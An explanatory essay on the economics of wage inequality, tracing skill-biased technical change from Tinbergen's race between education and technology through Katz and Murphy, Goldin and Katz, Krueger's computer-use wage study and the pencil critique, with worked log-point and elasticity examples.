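# Skill-biased technical change, wage polarisation and the move to task-based models of labour demand

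## Skills, tasks and the shape of the wage distribution

Skill-biased technical change is technical change that raises demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones at given wages. For most of the 1990s, economists relied on it to explain why American wages were growing more unequal. It fit the main evidence, which was that both the number of college graduates and their pay advantage over workers without degrees had kept growing since about 1980.

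A second fact fits this explanation badly. Between 1988 and 2008, American wages grew faster at the top and bottom of the distribution than in the middle, while the college advantage kept rising. Suppose that workers differ only in how much of a single skill they have, and that it sells at a single price. A cleaner has 2 units, a clerk 5 and an engineer 8, and the price rises enough to add 3 percent to pay for each unit. The cleaner's pay then rises by 6 percent, the clerk's by 15 and the engineer's by 24. Because a rise in the price of skill widens the whole distribution and a fall narrows it, no change in that one price can make the clerk lose ground to both the cleaner and the engineer, which is roughly what happened to middle-wage Americans over those twenty years.

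Economists eventually responded by analysing the tasks that make up work, some of which machines can take over, instead of the amount of skill a worker has. The change took well over a decade, and not everyone accepts that the newer account explains wages any better. Most of the disagreement is about a few measurements.

### Log points, premiums and percentiles

People who study wages nearly always work in logarithms and measure changes in log points, which are hundredths of a natural-log unit. An hourly wage that goes from $20 to $21 has risen by 5 percent, or by 100 × ln(21/20) = 4.9 log points. The two measures are close for small changes like this one but differ a good deal for larger ones. *Occupation Growth, Skill Prices, and Wage Inequality* (Böhm, von Gaudecker and Schran, 2022) reports that the number of IT experts in West Germany grew by 102 log points, or 178 percent, between 1985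 and 2010, while the number of machine operators shrank by 73 log points, or 51 percent. Changes in log points can also be added together. A wage that rises from $20 to $30 and then falls back to $20 has gone up 50 percent and down 33 percent, but it has gone up and down by the same 41 log points.

The college premium is the gap between the average log wages of college and high-school graduates. If two high-school graduates earn $800 and $1,250 a week and two college graduates earn $1,200 and $1,875, the average log wages of the two pairs differ by about 41 log points, so a typical college graduate earns 50% more than a typical high-school graduate. The better-paid high-school graduate still earns more than the worse-paid college graduate. The premium compares only averages, so it misses the wage differences within each group, which account for a lot of inequality.

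Percentiles measure the spread of wages directly. Ninety percent of workers earn less than the 90th percentile, and half earn less than the 50th, the median. The median full-time worker in the United States earned $1,251 a week in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The 90th percentile was $2,924, according to *Employed full time* (2026), a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. The gap between them, 85 log points, is upper-tail inequality. Lower-tail inequality is the gap between the 50th and 10th percentiles. If the 10th percentile were $700 (a made-up figure), lower-tail inequality would be 58 log points, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles would be the sum, 143.

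These are all relative wages, which compare one group's pay with another's. Real wages compare pay with prices and can move quite differently. Over the year to that quarter, the median rose by 4.6 percent and consumer prices by 3.9 percent, so the real median rose by a little under 1 percent. The 90th percentile rose by 0.8 percent, from $2,901 to $2,924, which is a real loss of about 3 percent. Upper-tail inequality therefore narrowed by nearly 4 log points. One year of survey data does not establish a trend. In October the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the median was up only 1.5 percent over the year to the third quarter, while prices had risen by 3.5 percent, so the real median had fallen. The puzzle about the middle concerns relative wages, so it leaves open whether the middle's real wage rose slowly, stood still or fell. Theories of technical change differ on that point.

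### The supply of skill

The standard supply-and-demand model sorts all workers into two groups, high-skill and low-skill. *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2011), a handbook chapter on which much later work builds, calls this two-skill model the canonical model. Workers within a group differ only in how much of the same kind of labour they supply, so one who does twice as much work as another counts double. H is the total amount of high-skill labour, L is the total amount of low-skill labour, and H/L is the relative supply of skill. An economy with 40 million units of high-skill labour and 80 million of low-skill labour has a relative supply of 0.5. If high-skill labour grows to 48 million units, the ratio rises to 0.6, an increase of 18 log points.

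The effect on wages depends on how readily employers substitute one group for the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which employers raise the H/L ratio when the relative wage of H falls by 1 percent. If σ is 1.5 and graduates become 2 percent cheaper relative to other workers, employers raise the ratio by 3 percent. Conversely, if the relative supply of graduates rises by 3 percent, their relative wage has to fall by 2 percent for employers to hire them all. The 18-point rise in the example would therefore cut the premium by 12 log points. If σ is near zero, employers need the two groups in almost fixed proportions, and even a small excess of graduates would sharply lower their pay. Supply barely affects the premium if σ is very large, because the groups are then close to interchangeable.

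So if the premium rises while H/L is also rising, demand has shifted towards graduates, and the cause is usually called skill-biased technical change. But the model contains only one relative wage, that of H to L, which is a formal version of the single price of skill in the cleaner-and-engineer example.

### What a bank clerk does

A task is a piece of work that yields some output, such as a typed letter or a clean floor. A skill is an ability that workers bring to the job and can use in many different tasks. A bank clerk's tasks include counting banknotes, entering deposits, comparing signatures with those on file, explaining savings accounts and occasionally calming a customer who does not recognise a withdrawal. The skills these tasks require include arithmetic, accuracy, tact and some knowledge of the bank's products. The occupation, "bank clerk", is the bundle of tasks that employers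 have grouped under one job title.

The distinction between skills and tasks makes no difference in the two-skill model, where a clerk without a degree is a unit of low-skilled labour, L, and produces whatever L produces. When a bank installs a cash machine, the clerk's skills and job title stay the same, but the bundle of tasks changes because the machine now counts out most of the banknotes. Accuracy with cash becomes less valuable to the bank, and tact possibly becomes more valuable.

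Automating some of a worker's tasks can raise or lower that worker's pay. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) uses construction as an example. Cranes, excavators and nail guns now do much of the lifting and digging, and a given job needs far fewer workers than it did fifty years earlier. The tasks left to people, such as guiding the machines and judging what to do next, became more valuable because each worker can now move much more earth. A labourer who can use a shovel but not an excavator will generally earn less. That labourer and an excavator operator may have left school at the same age, so years of education are a poor guide to which tasks a worker can do.

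The most important tasks in this literature are routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and so can be written as programs. Bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory work involve many such tasks, and those jobs were mostly in the middle of the pay scale.

### Jobs can polarise when wages do not

Job polarisation is growth in the employment shares of high-wage and low-wage occupations at the expense of middle-wage ones. Wage polarisation is faster wage growth at the top and bottom of the wage distribution than in the middle, so that upper-tail inequality rises while lower-tail inequality falls. Writers often conflate the two, partly because both happened in the United States during the 1990s. *Timing matters*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, objected that nobody had shown that the change in jobs caused the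 change in wages, only that the two coincided.

Job polarisation and wage polarisation can occur independently. A hypothetical workforce of 100 has 25 cleaners who earn $12 an hour, 50 clerks who earn $20 and 25 engineers who earn $40. If ten clerks' jobs disappear, and five of those clerks become cleaners and five become engineers, jobs polarise from 25/50/25 to 30/40/30. The 10th percentile wage is still $12, the median $20 and the 90th percentile $40. If instead everyone stays in their original job and the cleaners and engineers get a 10 percent raise, wages polarise but the mix of jobs doesn't change.

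Autor argues that whether growing demand for a job raises its pay depends on how easily workers can enter it. Pay rose for managers and professionals because computers made them more productive, customers bought more of what they produced, and newcomers needed five to ten years of university before competing with them. Cleaners, waiters and home health aides got little direct help from computers. Demand for their services does grow as society gets richer, but almost anyone can take the work, so extra demand creates jobs much more than it raises pay. Autor expects these wages to rise only when labour is scarce, as it was in the 1990s.

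The 2000s fit this fairly well. Between 2000 and 2007, employment in low-paid manual and service jobs grew faster than in any other category, and wages in them mostly fell. Autor has a "strong hunch" that this happened because people who would once have found clerical or factory work took these jobs instead and competed with the workers already there. This remains a hunch, although the studies Autor cites did find middle-skill workers moving into these jobs.

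Average pay in an occupation can also fail to reflect changes in demand because the people in it change, and this applies to well-paid jobs too. Böhm and colleagues used social security records to follow full-time West German men aged 25 to 54 across 120 occupations. The number of IT experts nearly tripled and the number of machine operators halved, but average pay in both occupations grew by about 10 percent. Across all 120 occupations, growth in employment was not correlated with growth in average pay. Among men who stayed in the same occupation, however, pay grew about one percentage point a year faster in occupations that doubled in size than in those that stayed the same size.

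An occupation's average wage can move in the opposite direction to the pay of the workers who stay in it, because entrants earned 21 percent less than the men already in the occupation, and leavers earned 16 percent less than those who stayed. Suppose ten programmers earn $40 an hour and rising demand increases their pay by 10 percent, to $44. If ten newcomers join at 21 percent less, about $34.80, the average falls to $39.40 even though all ten original programmers got a raise. The reverse can happen in a shrinking occupation. Suppose five machine operators earn $25 and five earn $21, an average of $23. If the five lower-paid operators leave and the others take a cut to $24, the average rises to $24.

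Böhm and colleagues distinguish an occupation's average wage from its skill price, the pay for a constant amount of skill. They estimate that a doubling of an occupation's workforce lowers its average skill by 12 percent, and that inequality between occupations would have been 70 percent greater by 2010 without these changes in who works in each occupation. Age accounts for about two-fifths of the effect, because the people who come and go are younger and have had less time to learn the job. The researchers estimate skill prices from a model of how workers choose occupations, and infer demand from the fact that estimated prices and employment rose together, so neither is observed directly. The raw pay gaps between entrants and incumbents, however, can be measured without a model, and they are enough to make average pay by occupation a bad test of whether demand has shifted.

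### Where the American figures come from

Nothing quite like the German records has been available for the United States. The large American surveys interview a fresh cross-section of people each time, and those that follow the same people for years are too small to break down into detailed occupations. Acemoglu and Autor use four household sources. Two come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. Each March, respondents report their earnings and weeks worked for the previous calendar year. In the rest of the survey's cycle, a rotating part of the sample reports pay in their current job, which gives an hourly wage. The other two sources are the Census of Population, taken once a decade, and the American Community Survey, which now covers the years between. Researchers use these to study narrow occupations because the samples are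 much larger.

The March figures usually appear as weekly earnings of full-time, full-year workers, and the monthly ones as hourly wages of all workers. These differences in measurement can make the two series diverge. If a manager earning $30 an hour goes from 40 hours a week to 50, her weekly earnings rise by 22 log points but her hourly wage stays the same. Longer hours at the top therefore raise measured inequality in the weekly series but not in the hourly one. The hourly data also include part-time workers, such as some cashiers, whom the full-time data leave out. Because many low-wage workers are part-time, the choice of sample matters most at the bottom of the distribution.

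The choice of sample can also distort job counts. In the German data, the number of kindergarten teachers tripled among prime-age West German men but rose by 57 percent when women and foreigners were included. American statistical agencies also revise their occupational codes every decade, which Autor concedes makes fully consistent counts over several decades essentially impossible. Some of the disputes over when low-wage jobs began to grow stem from how each side linked the codes across revisions.

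Many of the best-known charts have a "skill percentile" along the bottom, which ranks occupations by their average wage in a starting year (1979 or 1980 in Autor's case), not people by their own pay. A highly paid salesperson is therefore grouped with all other salespeople, somewhere in the middle. This is one reason why the rapid growth in pay of the top 1 percent barely shows in such charts, since the highest earners are spread over many occupations. The other reason is that the public Census files cap the largest incomes.

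## 1974 to 1992: the race between education and technology

In *The Impact of Education on Income Distribution* (1972), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen treated incomes as the prices of labour of different quality and explained those prices by supply and demand. He measured quality only by years of schooling, so supply was the number of people with each amount of schooling. Demand depends on how readily employers can replace one kind of worker with another, the subject of *Substitution of Graduate by Other Labour* (1974). Tinbergen published a book on income distribution in 1975.

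Heckman (2018), in *The Race between Demand and Supply*, credits Tinbergen with the image of a race between technology and education, which economists still use to explain the college premium. New technology raises employers' demand for educated workers, and schooling raises the supply. The premium rises when demand grows faster than supply, falls when supply grows faster, and stays the same when both grow at the same rate.

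Economists had mostly studied demand and supply separately. Educational planners asked how many trained people an economy would need, and treated the skill requirements of jobs as fixed. Human capital theorists, who analysed schooling as an investment, measured its rate of return and gave little attention to employers. Tinbergen put both sides in one model, estimated it on Dutch data and used it to work out how changes in taxes or technology would affect incomes. Heckman's one complaint about the 1975 book is that Tinbergen had let the skills a job requires respond to the skills available in the market in a 1956 paper, but let technology alone set them in his later empirical work.

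### More graduates at a higher price

In the United States, education seemed to be winning the race in the 1970s. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, found that college graduates' share of the total labour supply grew by 24 log points between 1971 and 1979. As one would expect with more graduates available, their real weekly pay fell by 10 log points over the same years, while that of workers with exactly twelve years of schooling rose by 1 log point.

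The graduate pay premium then stopped falling and began to rise. Between 1979 and 1987 graduates' share of labour supply rose by another 16 log points, but their pay went up by 8 and high-school graduates' pay went down by 4. The change was largest among people at the start of their careers. A college graduate with up to five years of experience earned 44 percent more than a comparable high-school graduate in 1979, and 82 percent more in 1987.

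Demand must therefore have shifted towards graduates by more than their supply grew. Working out how much more requires knowing how far a given increase in supply would have cut the premium by itself.

### Deriving the premium

The two-skill model supplies that number. It starts from a production function, a formula for the output that an economy gets from its low-skill labour L and high-skill labour H:

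Y = [(AL)^ρ + (BH)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and A and B are the productivity of low-skill and high-skill labour. Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution because σ is the same whatever the mix of workers. When σ is very large, ρ is close to 1 and output is nearly the sum AL + BH. When σ is near zero, production requires the two types of labour in nearly fixed proportions.

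Competing employers keep hiring until one more unit of labour adds exactly as much to output as it costs. Each wage therefore equals that unit's marginal product, which is the derivative of Y with respect to L or H:

low-skill wage = A^ρ × (Y/L)^(1/σ)

high-skill wage = B^ρ × (Y/H)^(1/σ)

Dividing the second by the first cancels Y, and taking logs gives the premium:

premium = ρ ln(B/A) − (1/σ) ln(H/L)

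The first term is technology and the second is supply. Tinbergen's race is the difference between them.

For example, let σ be 2, so that ρ is one half, and let the economy have 100 units of low-skill labour and 25 units of high-skill labour, with A and B both equal to 1. Output is (√100 + √25)² = 225, and high-skill labour earns 3 a unit while low-skill labour earns 1.5. If schools raise H to 100, output rises to 400 and both kinds of labour earn 2, so the premium disappears without any change in technology. If H instead stays at 25 and B rises to 4, output is again 400, but high-skill labour earns 8 and low-skill labour earns 2.

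Low-skill workers gain in both cases, because each kind of labour in this model becomes more productive when there is more of the other or when the other improves. However, Katz and Murphy found that the real pay of men with a high-school diploma and up to five years of experience fell by 20 log points between 1979 and 1987. The model can match the widening pay gap between these men and graduates, but better technology for graduates cannot by itself explain why the men's real pay fell.

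A technology that makes graduates more productive raises their relative pay only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers, is greater than 1. Suppose a firm needs exactly one engineer for every four technicians, and new software doubles what an engineer can do. The firm now needs one engineer for every eight technicians, so half its engineers are spare, and their pay falls as they compete for work. When σ is near zero, engineers' relative pay rises if technology makes technicians more productive.

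If B rises by 10 log points, every graduate supplies about 10 percent more labour, and the extra supply lowers its relative price per unit by 10/σ log points. Graduates' relative pay therefore changes by 10 − 10/σ, which is a gain of about 4 log points if σ is 1.6, no change if σ is 1, and a loss of 10 if σ is 0.5. Economists therefore distinguish skill-augmenting technology, which raises B relative to A, from skill-biased technology, which raises relative demand for skilled workers. Skill-augmenting technology is skill-biased only when σ is above 1, so any account of how technology affected graduates' pay depends on an estimate of σ.

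### Twenty-five March surveys

Katz and Murphy used 25 consecutive March rounds of the Current Population Survey, which cover earnings from 1963 to 1987 and about 1.4 million workers. They sorted these workers into 320 groups by sex, four levels of schooling and 40 single years of experience. To measure pay, they kept only full-time workers who had spent at least 39 weeks of the year in the labour force, so that they compared the same kind of worker from year to year. To measure supply, they counted the hours of everyone who had worked for at least a week, including part-timers and the self-employed, and weighted each group's hours by its average relative wage, so that an hour from a group with twice the pay counted double.

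Katz and Murphy first checked whether changes in supply alone could explain the changes in relative pay. If demand had been stable, groups whose relative supply grew would have tended to see their relative pay fall. They combined the 320 groups into 64, multiplied each group's change in relative pay by its change in relative supply, and added up the products. If demand is stable, the total should be zero or less. They did this for every pair among five periods, centred on 1965, 1970, 1975, 1980 and 1985. Among the six pairs that end by 1980, five totals were negative and the sixth was barely positive. All four comparisons with 1985 were positive, so supply alone could not explain the 1980s. After they removed a steady trend for each group, eight of the ten totals were negative. The total for 1980 to 1985 was still positive, which suggests that demand for educated workers and women grew faster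 in those years.

To estimate σ, they had to divide all workers between H and L. College graduates counted as H and high-school graduates as L. They counted a worker with some college as 0.29 of a college graduate and 0.69 of a high-school graduate, based on how closely that group's pay had followed the pay of each of the other two. They counted a high-school dropout as a little less than one high-school graduate.

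They also needed a stand-in for the technology term, which nobody can observe. They replaced it with a straight line in time and fitted the premium to 25 yearly observations:

premium = constant + 0.033t − 0.709 ln(H/L)

Here t is the year. The second coefficient is an estimate of 1/σ, so σ is about 1.41. The first coefficient means that the premium would have risen by 3.3 log points a year if relative supply had not changed. This corresponds to an increase of about 4.5 percent a year in the relative quantity of skilled labour that employers wanted at given wages.

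The equation accounts for about half of the variation in the premium, and Katz and Murphy thought it did a tolerable job except between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. They were "somewhat skeptical" of any σ estimated from 25 yearly observations, each of which depends partly on the one before. Even before allowing for that dependence, their standard error of 0.150 on the supply coefficient is consistent with a σ from about 1 to 2.4.

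This matters for the history of demand as well as for the size of one coefficient. Given a value of σ, one can run the model backwards and calculate how much demand must have grown in each period to produce the wages and supplies that the surveys recorded. For college graduates relative to workers with exactly twelve years of schooling, the growth in demand works out roughly as follows, in log points a year:

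| σ | 1971–1979 | 1979–1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 1.41 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | −2.1 | 8.4 |

If σ is low, relative demand for graduates grew almost steadily and changes in supply explain the movements in the graduate wage premium, whereas if σ is high, demand fell sharply in the 1970s and then rose rapidly. Katz and Murphy found the same pattern in their fuller data. Even at their own estimate of σ, demand has to accelerate in the 1980s, the years their linear trend fails to fit. Steady technological change combined with uneven growth in supply was therefore a reasonable reading of the data, but not the only one.

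Sex, schooling and experience accounted for only about a third of the differences in pay between workers in the surveys. Among workers alike in all three, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of weekly pay widened by 26 log points for men and 21 for women between 1963 and 1987. This gap began to grow in the early 1970s, when the college premium was falling. Katz and Murphy concluded that the changes in the gap and the premium were at least partly separate, and that demand for some kind of skill other than schooling had probably started to rise first.

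### A break-even rate for schooling

Acemoglu and Autor estimated the same equation for the same years, 1963 to 1987, in their handbook chapter:

premium = constant + 0.027t − 0.612 ln(H/L)

Their σ is 1/0.612, or about 1.6. Their supply coefficient is well within one standard error of Katz and Murphy's, so the two estimates do not really conflict.

The equation implies that the premium holds steady when the relative supply of skill grows by 2.7/0.612 = 4.4 percent a year. If supply grows by 5 percent a year, this growth lowers the premium by 0.612 × 5 = 3.1 log points a year while the trend adds 2.7, so the premium falls by about 0.4. If supply grows by 2 percent a year, the supply effect is only 1.2 log points, so the premium rises by about 1.5. Over a decade, the premium falls by 4 log points in the first case and rises by 15 in the second, with the same technology trend in both.

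Katz and Murphy's coefficients give a break-even rate of 4.7 percent, nearly the same although their σ is lower. Relative supply grew by about 4.5 percent a year over the period and the premium had almost no overall trend, so any version of the equation that fits the data has to break even at around that rate. The data determine the break-even rate much more precisely than σ, which governs how sharply the premium reacts when supply growth differs from that rate.

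Growth in the supply of educated workers slowed in the late 1970s. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, reports that Americans' average schooling at age 30 rose from 7.3 years for those born in 1876 to 13.2 for those born in 1951, or nearly 0.8 years per decade. For those born between 1951 and 1993, it rose by only 0.27 years per decade. The slowdown began with the first men to reach college age as the Vietnam draft was ending. Until then, men could put off military service by enrolling in college. The slowdown took a few years to show up in the workforce because each new class of entrants is small compared with the number of people already working.

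That delay is also why the equation can treat supply as given. Students may respond to a high premium by staying in school, but this year's premium cannot change how many of today's 45-year-olds went to college. Still, if supply does respond to demand, the estimate of σ can be wrong. One way to avoid this problem is to use changes in schooling that were unrelated to employers' demand. Antonio Ciccone and Giovanni Peri used differences between states in compulsory schooling and child labour laws from 1950 to 1990, and their estimates of σ cluster around 1.5. This independently supports a value in the range that the two national equations gave.

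### Ninety years of the race

An equation with 25 observations and only one big swing in the premium could easily fit well by chance. Goldin and Katz tested the model on the period from 1915 to 2005 in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2007), which became a chapter of their 2008 book of the same name. They had yearly data from 1963 and, before that, only data for 1915, 1940, 1950 and 1960. The 1915 data come from an Iowa state census, the earliest source to record both schooling and earnings. Iowa was not fully representative of the country, since immigrants made up about 16 percent of its workers, compared with 21 percent nationally.

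The college premium fell sharply from 1915 to 1950, moved unevenly until 1980 and then climbed until, by 2005, it was back at its 1915 level. Goldin and Katz's preferred estimate of σ is 1.64, almost the same as Acemoglu and Autor's. With that value, the average growth of supply and demand for college workers, in percent a year, was:

| Period | Relative supply | Relative demand | College premium |
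|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–1940 | 3.19 | 2.27 | fell |
| 1940–1960 | 2.63 | 1.79 | fell |
| 1960–1980 | 3.77 | about the same | little net change |
| 1980–2005 | 2.00 | about 3.5 | rose 0.9 a year |

Demand grew faster after 1960 than before, but the change around 1980 was mostly on the supply side. If supply had kept growing at 3.77 percent a year after 1980, demand growth of 3.5 percent would have left the college premium slightly lower in 2005 than in 1980. Instead, it rose by 23 log points. Goldin and Katz attribute only about 2.4 of those points to immigration, because immigrants were over-represented among people with very little schooling but about as likely as people born in the United States to have a degree. The main cause was that schooling among US-born Americans was rising more slowly than before.

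The first half of the century can be used to test whether the model works when the premium is falling. A high-school diploma was then the mark of an educated worker, and high schools were spreading fast. From 1910 to 1930 the supply of high-school graduates relative to workers without a diploma grew by 90 log points, and the premium for white-collar work fell by 26. Paul Douglas, an economist of the period, attributed part of the fall to office machinery, which had taken some of the skill out of clerical jobs. Goldin and Katz reject that explanation because pay fell almost as much in white-collar occupations that machinery had barely affected. They estimate that demand for educated workers grew by about 48 log points over the two decades, more slowly than supply.

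The supply and demand model fits some periods poorly. The premium fell much further in the 1940s than supply and demand can explain, and Goldin and Katz had to add a separate term for 1949, worth 14 log points. They point to wartime wage controls, strong unions and demand for war production workers. The model also fits the late 1970s poorly, as Katz and Murphy had found. Many union contracts in steel and cars then guaranteed raises in line with inflation and expected productivity growth. When productivity growth slowed, the raises continued, which lifted the pay of workers without degrees until the recession of the early 1980s ended the pattern. These explanations are plausible, but researchers proposed them after seeing the misfits. With only four observations before 1963, adding a special term for one of them also makes the test of the model much weaker.

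### Technology as a straight line

These equations contain no measure of technology. Goldin and Katz say that they infer technical change from wages, supplies and σ. Any force that shifted demand towards graduates at a steady pace would produce the same straight line, whether it came from machines, trade or changes in what people buy.

Katz and Murphy tried to find out how much of the steady growth in demand for educated workers came from changes they could measure. They divided the economy into 150 combinations of industry and occupation and measured how employment had moved between them, for instance from manufacturing towards professional services, which employ more graduates. These shifts explained about a third of the growth in demand. Trade had little effect before the large deficits of the 1980s. The rest of the growth occurred within industries and occupations, as employers used more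 educated workers to do what looked like the same business, and Katz and Murphy thought technology was the likely cause. Goldin and Katz add that, throughout the twentieth century, the industries that used more machinery and newer technology also employed more educated workers. Technology is therefore a good candidate, but neither finding measures how much of the growth it explains.

The trend implies a large rise in B/A, the productivity of graduates relative to other workers. In the two-skill model, the log premium rises by (σ − 1)/σ times the rise in log B/A, and this factor is 0.39 on Acemoglu and Autor's estimate. To raise the premium by 2.7 log points a year, B/A must have grown by about 7 percent a year, a fivefold increase between 1963 and 1987. Katz and Murphy's coefficients require about 11 percent a year, or a fifteenfold increase. It is hard to think of anything about graduates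 that improved so much.

Goldin and Katz had to let growth in the relative demand for college graduates slow from 1992, and Katz reports that their equation predicts too high a college wage premium for the 2020s.

Katz's production function has a separate term for the share of work activities that go to skilled workers. An increase in that share raises the premium even if nobody's productivity changes, so the trend may largely reflect work shifting to skilled workers from less skilled ones. This is a more modest explanation than a fivefold gain in graduates' productivity, but a regression using yearly premiums and supplies cannot distinguish the two, because both appear as the same coefficient on t.

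## 1993 to 2008: computers as the cause, and the first objections

By the end of the 1980s, many economists thought the computer was the technology behind the linear trend in these equations. The share of American workplaces with a personal computer had risen from under 10 percent in 1984 to over 35 percent in 1989. John Bound and George Johnson compared several explanations for the decade's wage changes and favoured changes in technology "brought on in large part by the computer revolution". Others blamed imports, which competed with the products of less educated workers. Both sides relied mainly on trends in whole industries or the whole economy, which could not show whether computers had affected anyone's pay.

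### The pay of people who used computers

Krueger's *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (working paper 1991, journal article 1993) looked at individual workers instead. In October 1984 and October 1989, the Current Population Survey asked roughly 62,000 people whether they used a computer with a keyboard at work, and asked a quarter of them about their pay. The share who used one rose from 25 to 37 percent overall, from 42 to 58 percent among college graduates, and from 19 to 29 percent among high-school graduates.

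In 1989, computer users earned 38 percent more an hour than other workers. Among workers with similar schooling, experience and other characteristics recorded in the survey, the gap was 21 percent. It fell to 14 percent when Krueger also controlled for occupation, using 44 groups, and to 11 percent when he controlled for industry as well. He doubted that researchers should control for occupation, since learning to use a computer may be how someone gets into a better-paid one.

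Employers may give computers to people who would be well paid anyway, and Krueger tried to check for this in several ways. People who used a computer only at home earned 7 log points more than people who used none, while people who used one only at work earned 18 log points more. If computer use were just a sign of ability, the two figures should have been similar. In 1989, secretaries who used computers earned 9 percent more than other secretaries. Krueger's assistants also telephoned temporary employment agencies in four cities. The 83 that answered put typical pay at $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical one without them.

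Other checks were less reassuring. Among 4,684 young workers with only a high-school education, computer users earned about 11 log points more whether or not Krueger controlled for grades, test scores and parents' schooling. But higher test scores were associated with slightly lower pay in these regressions, so they probably didn't measure whatever employers were paying for. Electronic mail was the computer use associated with the highest pay. Krueger attributed this to its use by senior executives, whose high salaries presumably did not result from knowing how to use it.

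Krueger used the pay gap between workers who used computers and those who didn't to estimate how much computers had contributed to the rising return to education. An extra year of schooling went with 7.6 percent more pay in 1984 and 8.6 percent more in 1989, a rise of 1.02 percentage points. Among workers with the same computer use, the rise was only 0.64 points, so computers accounted for 37 percent of it. When he let this pay gap vary with schooling, the share rose to about half.

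Graduates were 22 percentage points more likely than high-school graduates to use a computer in 1984, and 29 points more likely in 1989. If using one added 17 log points to pay in 1984 and 18.8 in 1989, computers contributed roughly 3.7 log points to the college premium in 1984 and 5.4 in 1989. That increase of 1.7 points over four years of college is about 0.4 points per year of schooling, close to the difference between Krueger's 1.02 and 0.64. The estimate depends on how much of the pay gap between computer users and non-users computers actually caused. If using one added only 5 log points, computers would explain less than a tenth of the rise in the college premium.

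### Pencils

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The returns to computer use revisited*, applied the same method to three large German surveys that asked about many kinds of equipment. German computer users had about the same wage advantage as American ones. But people who used a pen or pencil, a calculator or a telephone at work, or who worked sitting down, also earned a good deal more than otherwise similar people who did not.

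Nearly every adult in Germany can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for that skill. Pencil users must earn more because they or their jobs differ in ways that the surveys did not record. The same could be true of computer users. Krueger's figures for home use and for secretaries are some evidence against this, but his main comparison cannot rule it out.

The German results therefore undermine the pay gap between computer users and non-users as a measure of what computer skills are worth, but they do not show that those skills are worthless or settle whether computers made wages more unequal. Software that does the work of ten filing clerks lowers demand for clerks and may raise demand for managers who read the reports, even if those managers never use a computer. Comparing the pay of users and non-users would not capture this effect. Pencils also cannot explain why the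 wage structure changed in the 1980s, since there is no reason to think that their use spread in that decade.

Still, Spitz-Oener (2007) wrote in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* that research on the pay effects of computer use "effectively came to a halt" after the pencil result. The argument that computers were the cause came to rely more on changes in the mix of workers within industries.

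### More skilled workers in the same industries

Katz and Murphy had traced most of the growth in demand for educated workers to changes within industries and occupations, which fits new production methods better than imports or shifts in consumer demand. In *Changes in the Demand for Skilled Labor within U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, Berman, Bound and Griliches (1993) looked for the same pattern in 450 manufacturing industries. They used a government survey of factories that separates production workers from everyone else, a crude measure of skill that groups typists with engineers. The share of non-production workers rose between 1979 and 1987, and about 70 percent of the increase occurred within industries. The increase was larger in industries that invested more in computers and in research and development.

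Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998), in *Computing Inequality*, extended the exercise to the whole economy and measured skill by education. They split the yearly rise in college graduates' share of employment into the part due to the growth of industries that already employed many graduates and the part due to changes within 140 industries. The rises below are in percentage points a year, and those for the 1990s are ranges because they use two different starting surveys.

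| Period | Total rise | Rise within industries |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 1970–1980 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 1980–1990 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 1990–1996 | 0.30 to 0.46 | 0.26 to 0.51 |

In the 1960s, most of the rise in demand for skilled workers came from the growth of schools and public administration. After that, nearly all of it came from changes within industries, and it was faster in industries that used computers more. In a 1997 draft, Autor and colleagues calculated that computers might "explain" 30 to 50 percent of the acceleration in demand for skilled workers since 1970. They put "explain" in quotation marks, and they acknowledge in the published article that the link may not be causal. An industry might buy computers because it already employs many graduates, or it might buy computers and hire graduates for some other reason, such as a shift to more complicated products.

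The timing partly supports computers as the cause, but not the personal computer in particular. Employers began to hire graduates faster within industries in the 1970s, when computers were mostly large machines in big organisations. Using an elasticity of substitution of 1.4, Autor and colleagues estimated that total demand for college workers relative to others grew by 4.0 percent a year in the 1970s, 4.7 percent in the 1980s, and only 2.1 to 3.0 percent between 1990 and 1996. They found the slowdown surprising because computers and trade with poorer countries were still spreading.

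### Card and DiNardo's list of problems

The main objection in Card and DiNardo (2002), *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, was that overall wage inequality had levelled off in the 1990s while computer technology went on improving. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a Levy Economics Institute paper, had also found that most of the growth in inequality since 1979 came in the early 1980s. Only a quarter of American workers used a computer in 1984, so much of the widening came before most workers did.

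By Autor and colleagues' figures, the relative supply of college workers grew no faster in the early 1990s than in the 1980s, so a surge of graduates does not easily explain why the college premium rose more slowly. Growth in demand for these workers slowed, which should not have happened if computers were driving it. A new technology may still affect employers' demand more in its early years than later, but that is a different theory from steady skill-biased change and needs its own evidence.

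Card and DiNardo also asked whether the theory fitted changes in the pay gaps between particular groups. More women than men used computers at work (29 percent against 21 percent in 1984, and 43 percent against 32 percent in 1989), and the gender pay gap narrowed in the 1980s, which is the direction the theory predicts. But women's lead in computer use was mostly among workers without degrees, such as secretaries, while the pay gap narrowed among graduates too. At Krueger's estimated pay advantage for computer users, women's lead was also worth only about 1.3 log points in 1984 and 2.1 in 1989, so its growth would have narrowed the gap by less than one point in five years.

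White workers used computers more than black workers, and their lead grew from 6 to 11 percentage points, so the theory implies that the racial pay gap should have widened. In Krueger's surveys, the gap between comparable workers did widen by about 3.5 log points between 1984 and 1989, and computers account for roughly 1 of those points. But the result depends partly on the years chosen, since Card and DiNardo found that the gap had been fairly stable since 1980, even though pay for most other kinds of skill had gone up.

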